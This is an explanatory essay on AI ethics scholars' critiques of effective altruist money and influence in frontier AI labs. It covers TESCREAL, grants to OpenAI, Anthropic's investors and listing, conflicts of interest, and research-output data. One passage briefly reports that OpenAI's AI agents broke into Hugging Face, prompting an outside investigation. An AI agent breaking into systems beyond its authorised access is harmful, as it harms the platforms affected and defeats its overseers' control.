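# AI ethics scholars' critiques of effective altruist money and influence in frontier AI labs

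## Who the critics are and what they argue

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape in Oxford around 2011 and first focused on global poverty, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts. Over the following decade, several of its richest supporters began funding research on AI risk, and some put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models. Since late 2022, a number of AI ethics researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, have argued that this money steered research toward speculative dangers, concentrated power over AI in a small group, and gave many of the people who judge the labs a stake in them.

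Much of effective altruists' turn to AI rests on an argument about numbers. Many of them hold longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people. If that figure is right, an act that lowers the chance of human extinction by one part in 10²⁴ is worth 10³⁴ future lives on average. Explaining the view at a 2023 Truthdig event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that the 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty are a tiny number by comparison. Longtermists therefore give priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. Many of them rank artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual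 tasks, first among such risks.

Two research communities study what can go wrong with AI. AI ethics focuses on the harms of systems in use, including problems with bias, labor and accountability. It grew out of measurements of real products, such as Joy Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of unequal error rates in face analysis software. AI safety focuses on controlling powerful AI and preventing catastrophe. Its largest EA-linked funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

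The labels "safety" and "ethics" are themselves disputed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that if "safety" covers only extinction, a biased policing system is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. They add that "ethics" is no better as a label for one side, since longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Defining AI safety as any work that reduces harm from AI would narrow the dispute, but *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers tend to describe their goal, which is to prevent catastrophe from future systems.

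### From donors to harm

Gebru had met effective altruists long before they had influence in her field. At the Truthdig event, she recalled an acquaintance who, more than ten years earlier, had come back from an EA conference where the investor Peter Thiel gave the keynote. The acquaintance told her that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else, because so many people would live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, and she could ignore it because few people who built AI took such ideas seriously.

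Timnit Gebru co-founded the group Black in AI and worked at Google, where she helped write the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned about the race to build ever larger language models. Google forced her out at the end of 2020, and Simonite described the conflict in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). The paper came out in 2021. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI research.

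Gebru made her case against EA in Wired on 30 November 2022, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. The article starts with donors, a set of billionaires who had committed large sums to averting an AGI apocalypse. She names, among others, Thiel, Elon Musk, Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just gone bankrupt. At the time, 80,000 Hours, EA's career-advice organization, listed technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers.

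In Gebru's account, fear of AGI leads to building it because effective altruists think AGI is probably inevitable and see their task as making it "beneficial". Musk, Thiel and others founded OpenAI in 2015 on that promise. Five years later OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, and rivals began building larger ones. Former OpenAI vice presidents started Anthropic, mostly with money from EA billionaires.

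"Research priorities follow the funding," Gebru writes, and she describes how EA funding shapes them. EA groups received grants to recruit on major campuses and taught AI safety courses at universities such as Stanford. Bankman-Fried's charity sponsored a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, with $100,000 in best paper awards, more than Gebru had seen in any academic discipline.

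The last step in the argument is that the resulting products cause harm. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for writing scientific text, after three days because researchers had got it to produce articles on the benefits of suicide and of eating crushed glass. OpenAI had restricted the sharing of realistic generated faces, but dropped the restriction after the startup Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic". Gebru argues that marginalized people bear most of the damage from products like these.

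The causal argument is weakest in its middle steps. Galactica came from Meta, and the essay names no EA donor behind Meta or Stability AI. Blaming EA for their products requires showing both that GPT-3 started a race that would otherwise have come later or not at all, and that OpenAI owed its existence to people acting on EA grounds. The evidence that Musk and Thiel acted on EA grounds is thin, consisting of a speaking slot each at EA conferences and Musk's remark that longtermism is a "close match for my philosophy". The case of Anthropic is stronger because Bankman-Fried was one of EA's largest funders and was open about it.

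When a member reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader granted that the 2021 paper made a good case about present harms. The reader thought Gebru was wrong to treat safety research as captured by its investors' interests, and that the best rebuttal would be to start working on the harms she had listed.

### What the TESCREAL paper adds

Torres worked on existential risk for years as a member of the longtermist community. At the Truthdig event, they said they left because they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, had found the population ethics underlying longtermism weaker than they had hoped, and had studied utopian movements that turned violent.

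When Torres and Gebru began a paper together on the ideas behind AGI, they kept meeting the same people under different headings. Bostrom alone was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, had helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2023 they coined an acronym to save space. TESCREAL stands for:

- transhumanism, the project of radically enhancing human beings with technology
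- Extropianism, the first organized transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a runaway growth in machine intelligence
- cosmism, which looks forward to colonizing and re-engineering the universe
- Rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around the blog LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in First Monday in April 2024, and Jaiswal (2025) summarizes its argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the eugenics of Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. They connect the two through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. One of them, Julian Huxley, wrote in 1957 of humanity transcending itself and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and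 Torres also point to a preoccupation with IQ in these communities today, and to support there for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism.

Their second addition is that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". In one story AGI abolishes disease and death, in the other it kills everyone, and both assume a machine of godlike power. Prominent believers in the danger still think the potential benefits are worth the risk, so both stories end with the right people building AGI.

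The critics therefore object to the language AI companies use. They argue that a company that presents its AGI program as a safety project can call itself an "AI safety" organization while selling unsafe products and escaping responsibility for them. They say that describing machines as thinking has a similar effect because it shifts attention from the firm to the software. Meanwhile, in an example from the paper retold by Globaia, workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

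Gebru and Torres close by recommending that researchers work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. They draw on ordinary engineering: a tester can check a tool that translates one language against its specification, but nobody can write a complete test for a system that is supposed to do anything. They cite Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, as an example of what the AGI race crowds out. Its investors withdrew because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big models did poorly in those languages. Gebru's earlier Wired essay gave the example of Te Hiku Media, which builds language technology for te reo Māori under a license meant to ensure that data from Māori people benefits them first.

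Systems with a defined task can still do harm, as face analysis and the hospital algorithm that under-referred Black patients both did. But researchers could prove the harm in those cases because they had a definite task to measure each system against, which is a point in the remedy's favor.

### Three claims and what would test them

The essay and the paper run several accusations together, and different facts would sink each of them.

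The agenda claim is that EA-linked money (money from donors or foundations that publicly followed EA principles when they gave or invested it) moved research toward speculative risks and away from present harms. A rise in safety papers after a rise in grants wouldn't show that the money caused the shift, since ChatGPT could have alarmed everyone at once and produced the same pattern. Better evidence would be researchers who changed topic when a grant arrived, or ethics budgets that shrank as safety budgets grew. The claim would be in doubt if ethics research and press coverage of present harms rose alongside safety research, or if companies and governments paid for most of the new safety work. A predicted danger also stops being speculative once it turns up in real incidents, and early spending on it then looks more like foresight.

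Critics claim that EA-linked money gave a small, unaccountable group control over AI and AI policy. Testing that claim requires looking at who can overrule whom. Board seats, voting shares and staff in government offices are relevant, but a board seat gives influence at most. Disputes between the EA-linked side and another powerful party are better evidence of control. If the EA-linked side has a record of losing them, that would undermine the claim.

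The conflict claim, that funders, evaluators and advocates have financial or personal ties to the labs they judge, is the easiest to prove because shareholdings, salaries and grant records are enough to establish it. A conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. Selling the shares removes it, while disclosure and recusal only reduce the damage. Gebru's Wired essay barely makes this claim. The TESCREAL paper comes closer when it notes that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose executive director advised Musk's AI company xAI.

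The critics' claims about agenda and power do not depend on the thesis about eugenics. The Wired essay contains these claims and never mentions eugenics. A grant can redirect a laboratory's work or create a conflict of interest whatever the donor's intellectual predecessors believed about heredity. The account of those intellectual origins could also be right in every detail even if the money changed very little. Bristow and colleagues similarly observe that a research field can have objectionable origins and still develop in a valuable direction.

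### Ideology, profit or method

Other ethics researchers share much of this criticism, but they do not all blame the same thing. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose names are on that paper, replied on 31 March. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, and listed what the letter had left out: exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

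Yet they described the race to build bigger systems as a series of profit-driven decisions. This is in tension with the Wired essay, because if profit is enough to explain the race, EA money explains less of it. Their demands also had little to do with donors. They wanted laws that make companies label synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' output. They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make them either, which extends the conflict-of-interest claim well beyond EA.

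Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter set out a narrative that benefits the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and its FAQ acknowledged discrimination, damage to labor and concentrated economic power as present harms (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

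In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres said that ideology came first, with longtermists hyping AGI as a savior before billionaires bought into the idea and companies started building. The AI Now Institute gives the companies a larger role in *The AGI Mythology*, which says that firms such as OpenAI seized on the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

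The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023) that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety cannot answer the critical questions. They said that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the institutions and people around it, can limit both current and potential dangers. They want to widen AI safety, whereas Gebru and Torres mostly want to discredit the project it serves. In November 2023, Lazar helped organize a meeting at Stanford that brought together safety and ethics researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

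*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the German group AlgorithmWatch, argues that multiplying imagined catastrophes by very large hypothetical numbers looks neutral but draws attention away from immediate harms that are harder to count. It argues that this practice also lets people avoid democratic arguments about trade-offs that no technical fix will settle. This objection applies whether or not EA donors have invested in AI labs.

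*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, is a more recent paper and the closest to Gebru and Torres. It argues that AI safety became dominant through political and monetary influence, and adopts their account of the field's eugenic roots. Besides a large count of conference papers, it examines the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish, which set out the dangerous capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The frameworks center on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for racial or other discriminatory harm, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. This is good evidence of what the labs count as safety, but it does not show that donors decided it.

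Silva and Oduro also criticize their own side, faulting AI ethics for its roots in Western philosophy and for technical fixes that misread how society works. They are less fair to Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer. They quote him as calling superhuman machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but omit the part of his sentence saying that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention.

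### One movement or several

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan in the magazine Asterisk, is the fullest reply to the TESCREAL idea. Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will get strange soon and that AI will do much to shape it. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections, which a medieval peasant would need explained before their disagreements made sense. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats shared premises as a shared creed, as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs must hold the rest.

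Gebru and Torres write that these ideologies drive the AGI race even though not everyone who pursues AGI subscribes to them. That caveat covers an OpenAI engineer who has never heard of cosmism, but it does little for the person Brennan is defending, an effective altruist who worries about AI and has no wish to become posthuman. The paper still describes a "TESCREAL community" in which discriminatory attitudes are pervasive. Gebru conceded part of the point at the Truthdig event, where she said that people in the "REAL" half of the acronym (Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists) need not be transhumanists. Brennan has the stronger argument here, because transhumanism is what connects the bundle to eugenics, and without it the case against EA in particular rests on overlapping membership and on what individual members have said.

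The dispute is over both facts and values, so Brennan is only half right to call it a disagreement over facts. Brennan argues that someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. People who fear AI generally expect the threat soon and think the danger is substantial, so their case doesn't need the 10⁵⁸ arithmetic. Gebru's acquaintance at the conference did argue from a tiny probability, but that was one conversation long ago. Bristow and colleagues also trace the split partly to how likely people think uncontrollable AI is, but they find a difference in values too. Safety research tends to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics research puts the people who already bear the heaviest burdens first, so two people who agree on the odds of catastrophe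 could still choose to fund different work.

Agreement about the odds wouldn't settle who should be in charge, either. Brennan responds to suggestions of an EA conspiracy by pointing out that all social movements raise funds, court officials and advise their members on how to talk to journalists. That is a fair reply to the conspiracy claim. But EA donors also invested in the AI companies, which is less usual for a social movement, and how much that matters depends on what they bought and on what terms.

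## What the financial records show

OpenAI started in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Thiel and other donors. On current evidence, those pledges look like ordinary technology money. A donor's money isn't EA-linked just because the donor spoke at an EA conference, since organizers invite famous investors for many reasons. Musk praised longtermism in 2022, seven years after the pledge.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

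Money with a clear EA link reached OpenAI in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. OpenAI was already more than a year old. It had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, along with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

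The grant's terms support part of Gebru's account. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art, and it did not restrict the grant to safety work. It also wanted to be close to a lab explicitly trying to build transformative AI. Open Philanthropy was usually wary of supplying too much of a grantee's budget, but was comfortable here because OpenAI had significant other income.

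Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best fits for its strategy largely on the basis of its technical advisers' views. It did not say whether those advisers included Amodei and Christiano, who would then have helped make the case for a grant to their own employer.

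This is a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition, and the ties have since become closer. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and works at the company, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Her brother is its chief executive, though he now distances himself from EA. Three of the four people in the 2017 disclosure now work at Anthropic.

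Open Philanthropy published these ties itself, as its defenders can fairly point out, but it changed its practice a few months later. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* still requires staff to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approves a grant. Since August 2017, though, it has generally not published them, and it removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that were already public knowledge or that readers needed to understand a grant. An outsider can therefore check the OpenAI grant for conflicts of interest far more easily than most later ones.

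### Who paid for Anthropic

Anthropic (2021) named Tallinn as the lead investor in its first funding round, of $124 million. The other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker with roots in EA. Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, which Anthropic announced in 2022. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, along with two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Anthropic did not list Moskovitz among the investors in that round.

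Gebru was right that most of the $704 million Anthropic had raised came from EA billionaires. Anthropic did not publish the amount each investor paid, but Bankman-Fried alone put in $500 million, or 71% of the total. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) put Anthropic's valuation at the time of his investment at $3.4 billion. Money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research would push the EA-linked share higher, while Schmidt's contribution keeps it below 100%.

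The money Sam Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic may not have been his. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reports that he was illegally using FTX customers' money for numerous other bets when he made the investment. The investment bought 13.5% of Anthropic in late 2021, and later funding rounds diluted the stake to about 8% by 2024.

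FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the whole stake that year to repay customers. In March they agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers at roughly $30 each. An Abu Dhabi investment company agreed to pay $500 million, as much as Bankman-Fried had paid for the entire stake, according to The Block. Jane Street, the trading firm where he had once worked, agreed to pay $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity agreed to pay $50 million. The estate collected about $1.3 billion from all its sales, about $800 million more than FTX had paid, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026).

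Two figures in the coverage of this sale need correcting. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion, which appears to be the total for all buyers. EconoTimes values the whole stake at $117.6 billion by applying its 2024 percentage to a 2026 valuation, ignoring the shares Anthropic issued in between. The $35 billion in Grigera Naón's headline is a better estimate of the stake's value at the listing. A Gulf state's fund, Wall Street firms and other outside buyers bought what had been the largest EA-linked investment in Anthropic, and the profit went to FTX's creditors.

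Since 2022, money from other investors has far exceeded the early rounds. Forge's *Anthropic stock* puts the company's total private funding at $118.15 billion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Amazon has committed a total of up to $33 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Fortune (2026) reports that Google has committed up to $40 billion and holds a stake of about 14%, and cites estimates that put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens.

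| Money for Anthropic | Amount | Multiple of the $704 million raised by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All private funding before the listing | $118.15 billion | 168 |
| Share offering, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | 115 |
| Google's commitment | up to $40 billion | 57 |
| Amazon's commitment | up to $33 billion | 47 |

These rows overlap because the private total includes part of Amazon's and Google's money. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports, from the final prospectus, that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale. About $10 billion of that came from Google. Even if all of the first $704 million were EA-linked, it would be about 0.3% of the money Anthropic has raised.

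But that percentage understates the early investors' contribution. Bankman-Fried's $500 million bought 13.5% of the company, while the public offering raised 163 times as much for about 5.4%. The early money also funded a company of about 40 people that had not yet shown it could sell anything. Schmidt invested in the first round, which suggests that Anthropic could have found other backers, but nobody knows how many or on what terms. EA-linked money probably mattered a good deal to Anthropic's start, but it cannot explain the company's present size.

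The largest financial conflicts around Anthropic don't involve EA either. Amazon owns part of the company, sells its models to business customers, and expects Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Fortune reports that Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. That is 24 times the total Anthropic had raised by 2022.

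### Who gains from the listing

Moskovitz's stake would be worth billions of dollars today. A spokesman for him and Tuna told the New York Times that the couple moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling the stock (article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz, who has served as a nonvoting board observer, said that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down.

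The transfer addresses the worry that Moskovitz might shape AI safety funding to make himself richer, but not the worry that a charity's budget could depend on Anthropic's share price. The public can't judge how serious the second worry is without knowing the nonprofit's name, because that depends on who controls it and what it funds. His call for a slowdown counts in his favor, since a slowdown could well cost a shareholder money.

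Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, together worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's listing documents call these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), they sold 23.65 million shares at the listing, worth nearly $2 billion at $83 each. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that they could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the controlling founder vote is cast.

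Funding for the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is more certain because the company has already put 846.8 million shares into it. That was 5% of the company in June 2026, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which can give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. The company says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). It has not said when the fund will start paying out.

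About half of Anthropic's staff use a third route, a donation program in which the company adds three shares for every share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for every share pledged by a newer one. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in stock sends $4 million to charity. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

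It is too early to call all of this money EA-linked. Olson notes that some founders and employees have close ties to the movement, but most of the recipients have not been chosen, and the nonprofits hoping for donations range from global health to animal welfare. The amount that a charity expecting Anthropic stock would receive depends heavily on the share price. The fund, the employee pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $136 billion at $83, so a $12 fall in the share price lowers their value by about $20 billion.

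### From a shareholder to a safety investigation

One chain of funding runs from Anthropic's shares to an outside judgment of its main rival:

1. Moskovitz bought Anthropic shares in 2021, as the company's own announcement confirms.
2. He and Tuna supply most of the money that Coefficient Giving grants.
3. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, with a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.
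4. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate its AI agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The financial links are real, but the first had weakened by the time of the investigation in summer 2026, because Moskovitz had given up the shares. If the unnamed nonprofit pays for grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, Redwood's main funder still has an interest in Anthropic's success. If the nonprofit does unrelated work, little of the conflict remains beyond Moskovitz's attachment to a company he helped start.

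It is also unclear which way this interest would bias the investigation. An Anthropic shareholder might welcome a damning report on OpenAI, or might fear that it would lead to regulation of both companies. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose its own investigators. That conflict of interest is more immediate than any in the grant records, and it would exist no matter who funded Redwood.

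A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's findings, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Evidence of bias would include evaluators with Coefficient Giving money rating Anthropic more gently than other evaluators did on the same tests, or a group losing its grant after criticizing the company. The funding records establish neither. The tie still deserves attention by Anthropic's own standards. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust that elects most of its board as a body of "financially disinterested trustees", a standard that a donor who owned Anthropic shares would fail.

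The wider problem is the money that safety groups hope to receive. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That figure covers all causes, so only part of it would go to AI safety. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on the labs' valuations. A small nonprofit hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever Moskovitz does with his own shares. Some advocates take money directly from a lab, such as Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026.

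EA's leaders say critics exaggerate AI's place in the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health and development "gets much more money than AI", though the eNCA report gives no figures. He may well be right, but his reply does little to answer the conflict-of-interest claim, which depends on how much of a safety nonprofit's income comes from one donor. The New York Times describes Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, and he could be that even if he spent most of his fortune on malaria.

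### The same test for AI ethics

Gebru's DAIR began in 2021 with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, according to Tech Brew (2021). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* also names the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) lists nearly $200,000 for DAIR and $300,000 for Black in AI, which Gebru also helped found. None of these funders was a frontier lab, and the amounts are small compared with a $30 million grant.

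But in 2024 the Ford Foundation, one of DAIR's founding funders, bought a small part of Bankman-Fried's Anthropic stake from the FTX estate. Ford paid $5 million, the Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, together less than 1% of the sale, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. (ImpactAlpha disclosed that Ford is one of its investors.)

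The foundations hoped to raise workers' interests with Anthropic as shareholders, though they expected $7.5 million to buy little influence. They also saw a risk that their reputations would give Anthropic credit it hadn't earned, and each said it was ready to sell if the company failed to live up to its stated values. Selling has since become more costly. ImpactAlpha's *SpaceX, Anthropic IPOs set to unlock billions in liquidity for impact LPs* reports that their stake had grown more than 30-fold by June 2026, and that the Cummings foundation's part could return at least three times what it gives away in a year.

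The conflict of interest that critics see in AI safety funding also exists in AI ethics, where the Ford Foundation has held Anthropic shares and has funded people who judge Anthropic. But this case is much weaker. Ford's $5 million stake was about 0.03% of its $16 billion in assets, and it bought the shares more than a year after Gebru's Wired essay, so the purchase cannot have influenced what she wrote. Her criticism of Anthropic also goes against the interests of its shareholders.

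Technology companies have been a greater danger to the independence of AI ethics research than EA funders have. Google's removal of Gebru is more direct evidence of a funder's pressure than anything in EA grant records. When DAIR opened, Gebru wrote in the Guardian that the leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and that antagonizing a potential funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. DAIR planned to earn part of its income from consulting to rely less on donors.

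Researchers who study AI's present harms could now get funding from a frontier lab. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labor market, one of the subjects critics accused safety donors of neglecting. Anyone who accepts that money to study how Anthropic's products affect jobs will have a direct financial tie to the company.

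## Whether the money changed what researchers study

Whether effective altruist money changed what researchers study depends on what would have happened without it. AI ethics loses nothing if a donor funds AI safety research instead of malaria nets. It does lose if the donor would otherwise have funded ethics research, or if the new safety jobs attract people who would have done that research. The critics have a stronger case that ethics lost researchers than that it lost funding. AI safety and AI ethics recruit from the same computer science departments, but the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which helped start Gebru's institute, do not depend on effective altruist donors.

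### How donors built a field

In a 2024 paper in First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, described how the AI safety community formed. They studied four ways it recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. In their account, the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's short-lived grantmaker, strengthened this community and spread its ideas.

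The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethical consequences of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book Superintelligence, follows the forums, decides to work on AI risk and ends up building language models at a tech company. Donors can support almost every step of that path, so their influence goes well beyond funding papers.

But the study can't measure displacement, because Ahmed and colleagues looked only at the safety community and not at parallel ones. Their student started out interested in ethics, but interviews or forum posts from inside one community can't show how many real students would have joined an ethics lab if there had been no campus group.

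Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, including universities. EA-linked donors also pay for much of the training of new researchers. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs beginners with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, so these donors face little competition.

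Transformer also describes the closest thing to a case of researchers changing topic, a move into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings. The field has become fashionable among young safety researchers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had drawn some academic language researchers into it, and added that "Funders need grant recipients." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm misguided and blames Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

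This supports the claim that funders can steer academics. It is weaker evidence that funders steer them toward speculation, since interpretability researchers examine the inner workings of existing models, and people looking for bias can use the same methods.

### Whether ethics research shrank

If safety money had displaced ethics research on a large scale, the number of ethics papers should have fallen, or at least stopped growing. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both.

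| Year | Safety and ethics papers combined |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 |
| 2021 | 667 |
| 2022 | 938 |
| 2023 | 1,181 |
| 2024 | 1,871 |
| 2025 (without two of the largest conferences) | 1,275 |

These totals don't separate the two fields, but they rule out a general collapse in ethics research. Even if every paper in 2020 was purely about ethics, that would leave 2,449 ethics papers for the next five years, or about 490 a year, so ethics output would have stayed roughly level. If ethics had the same share in 2020 as over the whole period, its later yearly average was more than double its 2020 output. An average could hide a late decline, and ethics might have grown faster without the safety boom.

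The near-even split overstates the share of ethics papers at general AI conferences because the sample includes the two main AI ethics conferences. Those two supplied 1,349 papers, while the one specialist conference on the safety side supplied 112. If nearly all of the 1,349 are ethics papers, the rest of the sample has roughly 2,900 safety papers and 1,600 ethics papers.

That lead doesn't measure interest in extinction, though, because the safety keywords include "robustness", "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "testing", and only one of the eight keyword groups covers catastrophic outcomes. In a trial, the keywords also had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. It agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of a sample of 120 decisions.

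Roytburg and Miller mainly study who works with whom. They measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people in the same category. That share was 83.1%, well above what chance would produce. But they calculated it for the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, and 51% of those authors had work that matched both keyword lists, so the camps are less separate than the 83.1% suggests.

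Another of Roytburg and Miller's headline findings is weaker. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers. But their detailed results are about authors, and show that the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two camps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most co-author networks are connected largely through a few prolific people, whatever the subject.

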